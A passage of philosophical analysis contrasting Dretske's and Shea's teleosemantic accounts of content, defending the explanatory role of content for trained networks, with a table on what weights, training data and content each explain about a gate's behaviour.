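Ludwig's objection from order has much less force against Shea's view. Dretske wanted content to explain the wiring, which had to exist before the state could have its content. Shea mainly uses content to explain how well the system performs once it has that wiring, so a state that acquired its content in training can help to explain a later success. Shea keeps Dretske's claim that past learning helps to explain why the system is organised as it is.

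A critic could say that correlation, function and robust performance fully explain the output, so the word "content" is unnecessary. Shea answers that listing these properties separately makes the explanation more complicated and leaves out the fact that they tend to occur together. If the critic accepts that they form a real cluster, and that this cluster explains success and failure, the only remaining disagreement is whether to call it representation. The cluster is more useful for explaining why a network does well in one place and badly in another than for predicting its next output, where it may add little.

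The table shows what each kind of fact contributes to explaining a trained gate's behaviour, assuming a learning-history account of content and a network complex enough for Shea's account to apply.

| Question | Activations and weights | Training data | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the network give this output now? | They determine the output, given the input | They add nothing once we know the weights | It adds nothing to the calculation |
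| Why is the network wired this way? | The starting weights explain some details, such as the signs of the gate's connections | Together with the learning rule, they explain which features control the output | It points to the correlation that mattered, but isn't a further cause |
| Why did the output succeed or fail? | They show how the network produced the output | They help to set the standard of success and explain why the network usually meets it | It tells us whether the state was right about the animal, and so whether an error in that state explains a failure |
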